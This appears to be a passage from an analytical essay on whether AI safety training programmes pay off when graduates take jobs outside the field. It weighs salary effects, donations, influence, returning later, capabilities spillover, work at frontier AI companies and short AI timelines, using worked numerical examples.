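Among people working outside AI safety, comparing the pay of those who did the programme with the pay of those who didn't could be badly misleading. Suppose a programme admits 100 people and narrowly rejects 100 others. In each group, half are strong engineers who would earn $200,000 outside the field and half are weaker ones who would earn $120,000. The programme helps 40 of its strong engineers get safety jobs, while only 10 of the strong engineers it rejected get one.

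The trained people outside the field are then ten strong engineers and 50 weaker ones, who earn about $133,000 on average. The rejected people outside it are 40 strong engineers and 50 weaker ones, who average about $156,000. Comparing the two groups makes the training appear to reduce pay by about $22,000 a year, although it changed nobody's pay outside the field. To avoid this error, researchers could compare everyone admitted with everyone narrowly rejected, including those in safety jobs. That would show how the programme changed pay overall, but estimating its value to people who left would require further assumptions.

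Pay also varies so much between people that small effects would be almost impossible to detect. If salaries typically differ from the average by about $80,000, a study would need about 250 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of $20,000 a year. To detect $3,375, the amount the course alone added to LaunchCode students' yearly pay, it would need about 8,800 per group, far more people than finish research fellowships in a year. Accounting for earlier pay would reduce these numbers, but even the whole field working together could probably detect only large gains or losses.

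Programmes could still learn something useful from the much simpler exercise of recording the current job of every former participant, including those who left the field. Coefficient Giving, which funds many of these programmes, could require this in the common standards for tracking results that it is considering after the career-programme funding round described in its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). BlueDot had already looked up all 342 people it admitted in 2022. Recording the job titles of the other 219 would have taken little extra work and would at least have shown how many of them used machine learning at work.

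## Whether a job elsewhere serves the learner's original aim

Many people train for AI safety to make a catastrophe less likely, and would have studied something else if they had mainly wanted higher pay. Their training can raise their earnings without serving that aim. Suppose an engineer learns to fine-tune language models, gets no safety job and joins an advertising company that pays her $30,000 a year more. She recovers the cost of a five-week course in about seven months, but her training hasn't made AI safer. A civil servant who takes the same course in the evenings may never earn more because of it, but may learn enough to object when her ministry wants to let an AI agent change the power grid's control software without a human check.

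For someone who cares only about AI risk, the advertising job's residual value (R in the break-even model) is about zero, however well it pays. If the job made AI more dangerous, R would be negative. With the earlier numbers (C = 60 and S = 200), the learner needs a 30% chance of getting a safety job to break even when R is zero, and a 39% chance when R is −30.

### Donating from a higher salary

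Donations are the easiest contribution to measure. An engineer who earns $180,000 a year outside the field and gives 10% of it to an organisation that does safety research donates $18,000 a year. If a junior researcher costs the organisation $150,000 a year including overheads, and the whole gift goes on research, the donation covers 12% of that cost, ignoring tax. But if the engineer already earned $180,000 before she studied machine learning, she could have given the same amount without the training.

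Only the donations that the training adds count as its benefit. If it raises her pay by $3,375 a year, as LaunchCode's course did for its students, giving 10% of the rise adds about $340 a year, enough to fund 0.2% of a researcher. She also gave up $17,000 in pay to study, and with it $1,700 in donations, which would take five years to make up. Recovering the lost pay would take just as long, and the two times are equal for any fixed percentage she gives. So if the training doesn't raise her salary enough to make up for the lost pay, it won't increase her total donations either, unless it changes the percentage she is willing to give. A course that persuaded her to give 10% instead of 2% would add $14,400 a year, over 40 times what giving 10% of the pay rise adds. Nobody seems to have measured whether safety courses have this effect.

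The recipient must also be able to turn the money into useful work. Supervisors are scarce, so an organisation given another $150,000 may still be unable to add a researcher. Much larger donations may also be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion when it went public, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If 1% of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would be $112 million a year, about 6,000 times the engineer's gift.

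That money may come late or go to other causes, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A small donor also matters more to a small fund. Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks directed just over $1 million to projects on advanced AI in six months, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Half a year of the engineer's donations would have been a little under 1% of that.

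### Influencing colleagues and the public

An engineer on an ordinary product team might suggest testing a model for dangerous behaviour before release. This serves her original aim only if the product could contribute to serious harm, the team follows her suggestion, and nobody else would have made it. A product that lets AI agents run commands on thousands of customers' servers could probably contribute to serious harm, but an insurer's chatbot probably couldn't.

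The evidence on influence is mostly opinion about the big AI companies. For *Anonymous advice*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities, and 11 replied. One thought that much of the good safety researchers do comes from their influence on the organisations and fields they work in. Another favoured taking a job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior. A third advised people to spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, because criticism counts for more when it comes from a high performer. On this advice, someone fresh from a course should not expect to change much for some years.

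An engineer at a bank can speak to the public about AI more easily than one at an AI company. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that he would need Anthropic's approval to write publicly about his work there, though he could otherwise write freely about AI. The engineer at the bank has no such restriction, and she has no shares in an AI company that could make listeners doubt her motives.

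The learner's conversations about AI only help if people listen to her and then do something differently, such as vote for another candidate or change how they use AI at work. She also has to argue well. 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024) warns that people who argue badly can make the case for caution look unconvincing. Having trained a model and watched it misbehave probably helps her argue well, although a few weeks of reading might help just as much. There is no good evidence on how much these conversations achieve.

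### Gaining experience and returning

Someone can also work elsewhere for a few years and then apply for safety jobs again. 80,000 Hours suggests machine learning jobs at companies that build AI products without advancing the most powerful systems, and says people can learn relevant skills as software engineers at large technology firms. Such experience should appeal to employers with little time to supervise, but many also want a track record in AI safety, so five years at a software company may not be enough. Spending one day a week on a safety project over those five years would add up to a full working year and give the applicant safety work to show employers.

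The learner must also still want to return to safety work. One person 80,000 Hours consulted would not be surprised if someone joined OpenAI or Google DeepMind to learn machine learning, made friends there and came to think the risks were overblown, without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Another warned about staying in a comfortable job, getting promoted and "never quite getting around to" the most important safety work. High pay makes leaving harder, especially when the company rewards people more for staying.

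Ordinary companies put less pressure on people to change their minds about AI risk, but their employees may meet nobody who cares about it. If 15% of the people who still plan to return drop the plan each year, 44% will still have it after five years. The 15% is a guess, because nobody has published figures on how many people leave for experience and come back.

### Skills that also make AI more powerful

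An outside job can also work against the learner's aim. An engineer who can build an environment for testing an AI agent can also build one for training it to be more capable. The skills that transfer best, such as programming and training models, are also the ones capabilities teams use most, which is why ARENA screens applicants for their interest in safety. Few people on those teams need theoretical results about idealised agents. Clay estimates that roughly 4.5% of fellows work at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams, which suggests that only a minority take such jobs, at least among people with visible LinkedIn profiles.

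AISafety.info's *How can I do machine learning programming work to help with AI* warns against continuing harmful work "because of a vague plan to stay in the ML area". It recommends that people who see no path from their job to alignment consider saving money to work on their own projects later, or donating it. AISafety.info also warns that work on companies' safety teams often leaks to other teams and improves the technology.

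Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example of this overlap. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce better-rated ones. It is widely considered an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots more useful and arguably sped up the whole field.

How far the warning applies depends on the job. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data does most to hasten very powerful AI, and that fine-tuning and building applications do less, although successful products attract investment that funds faster progress. One contributor to *Anonymous advice* thought there was no plan for keeping advanced AI from destroying the world, but still said that people could take an AI job at a company that doesn't push the limits of the technology, publish its research or draw others into the field. By that standard, the concern is small for a learner who adapts an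 existing model for a hospital and much more serious for one who makes the largest models cheaper to train.

### How much harm one more worker does

Some people think even capabilities jobs do little harm, because so many others already do the work. One expert 80,000 Hours consulted noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a big machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would be an increase of 1/6,000. The expert thought that what a safety-minded researcher learned, and the influence they gained, would probably be worth much more than that. By comparison, Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

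Suppose 6,000 capabilities researchers produce a year's progress in a year. One more researcher working for a year then brings powerful AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. Suppose also that 600 safety researchers produce a year's progress in safety in a year. One more then adds 1/600 of a year, or nearly 15 hours. If each hour of lost preparation time cancels an hour of safety progress, someone who spends one year on capabilities and the next on safety still achieves 90% of what the safety year alone would have achieved.

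The answer depends heavily on how much harm the lost hour does. Governments and the public also lose time to prepare, so losing an hour might do far more harm than losing an hour of the safety field's output. If it does ten times as much, the year on capabilities cancels out the year on safety. Another of the experts, who was fairly relaxed about junior capabilities jobs, said they would probably think differently if advancing capabilities by a month did much more harm than advancing alignment research by a month did good.

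Averages can also mislead. A critic of capabilities work in *Anonymous advice* argued that a small number of top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress, so talented people should be especially careful. But this implies that 1/6,000 is too high for a beginner, and probably that a beginner would add less than 15 hours to safety research.

A person deciding alone may reasonably ignore bringing powerful AI forward by an hour and a half, but if 600 people accept the argument, they bring it forward by over five weeks. The expert who gave the 1/6,000 figure said that the argument didn't apply to large labs or funders. The combined effect should also worry anyone who gives the same career advice to thousands of readers.

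80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts, but doesn't reject it in every case. It is less sympathetic to the related claim that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and doing harmful work better than the next candidate makes things worse.

Faster progress may also have some benefits. If researchers hold back now while computing power keeps growing, AI could later improve very suddenly, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. This is a reason to doubt that every hour of delay is valuable, but it does little to help someone choose between two particular jobs.

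### Jobs at the leading AI companies

80,000 Hours thinks a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some of its readers. It mainly recommends jobs there in safety research, governance and information security, and advises people to avoid most others, including sales and making models more powerful, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good".

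For people who do trust the leadership, a job outside safety could still be the best step. A responsible company could set an example for the industry, so anyone who helps it succeed would indirectly be helping with safety. Anthropic's 2023 policy on when it would be safe to build more powerful models seems to have influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours also considers these companies among the best places to learn about AI, and thinks that early in a career, learning can matter more than immediate impact. In *Anonymous advice*, one expert said that early-career people should probably take such a job if they can get one and would enjoy it more than their other options, because what they learn is likely to do more good than their work does harm.

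However, 80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler (2024) wrote in a post with the same title as the review that they had revised the review because events over the previous year had made them more concerned about these jobs. In spring 2024, several senior safety staff left OpenAI, reportedly after their team did not get the computing power the company had publicly promised. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president. This is relevant to its advice but doesn't make the advice wrong.

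Critics think the advice is still too permissive. One expert in *Anonymous advice* thinks capabilities work hastens the end of humanity, which outweighs anything a worker might learn or any influence they might gain. Another calls it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up AI in the hope that better models will help alignment research or that a friendly company will build advanced AI first. Some critics say safety research at these companies mostly serves their products, and that recommending jobs there makes the companies look more trustworthy than they are.

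Critics also dispute the argument about learning. The leading companies are so selective that most people they hire for research could probably do good research elsewhere already. Someone who trained for AI safety and got no offers is therefore unlikely to get one from OpenAI either. A person who does get one can usually learn much of the same engineering at a company that isn't racing to build the most powerful AI. So the case for taking a capabilities job as training is weak, unless the job teaches something important that other employers can't.

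Carlsmith is more favourable about joining Anthropic. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks some people could do good there even if the company did harm overall. He accepts that it may already employ too much of the field's talent. But he joined to help design the character and values of the company's AI model, Claude, so his reasons don't apply to an engineer who makes the model cheaper to train.

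Carlsmith also took precautions that many learners can't. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, and he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. Someone who has spent their savings on training and has never written down what would make them quit is in a much weaker position. They could at least decide in advance what would make them leave and ask a friend outside the company to hold them to it.

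### If advanced AI arrives soon

A plan to return later loses value if advanced AI arrives first. Suppose a person with an offer of a safety job can start now and do 1 unit of good a year, or work elsewhere for five years and then do 3 units a year in safety. Suppose also that nobody can do useful safety work once advanced AI arrives.

| When advanced AI arrives | Start now | Return after five years |
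|---|---|---|
| In 4 years | 4 | 0 |
| In 15 years | 15 | 30 |

If the person is certain to return, gaining experience first is better on average unless the chance of the early date is above 79%. But if the chance of returning is only 44%, the 30 falls to about 13, and starting now is better whichever date is right. With these invented figures, someone who has an offer should worry about losing interest at least as much as about when advanced AI will arrive.

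A rejected applicant can't choose the option in the first column. Their alternative to an outside job is to keep searching, often without pay, and they may still have no safety job in four years. So even if they expect advanced AI soon, an outside job sets back their original aim less than it would if they could choose that option.

There are good reasons to take an early date seriously, such as the rapid improvement of OpenAI's agents at short research tasks. But nobody knows how long the harder tasks will take, and someone who thinks the early date has a 50% chance should also plan for the other 50%. A person who abandons every long-term plan will be badly placed if the field still needs experienced people in 2035.

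Even so, short timelines hurt some plans more than others. One of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted pointed out that if AI arrives sooner, people have less time to reach positions of influence, so a plan to become a senior manager and then change a company is especially risky. But a donation can pay for research this year, and someone with a four-day week can spend the fifth day testing models. A job outside AI safety that leaves enough money or time for either does some good if AI arrives early, and builds experience in case it doesn't.
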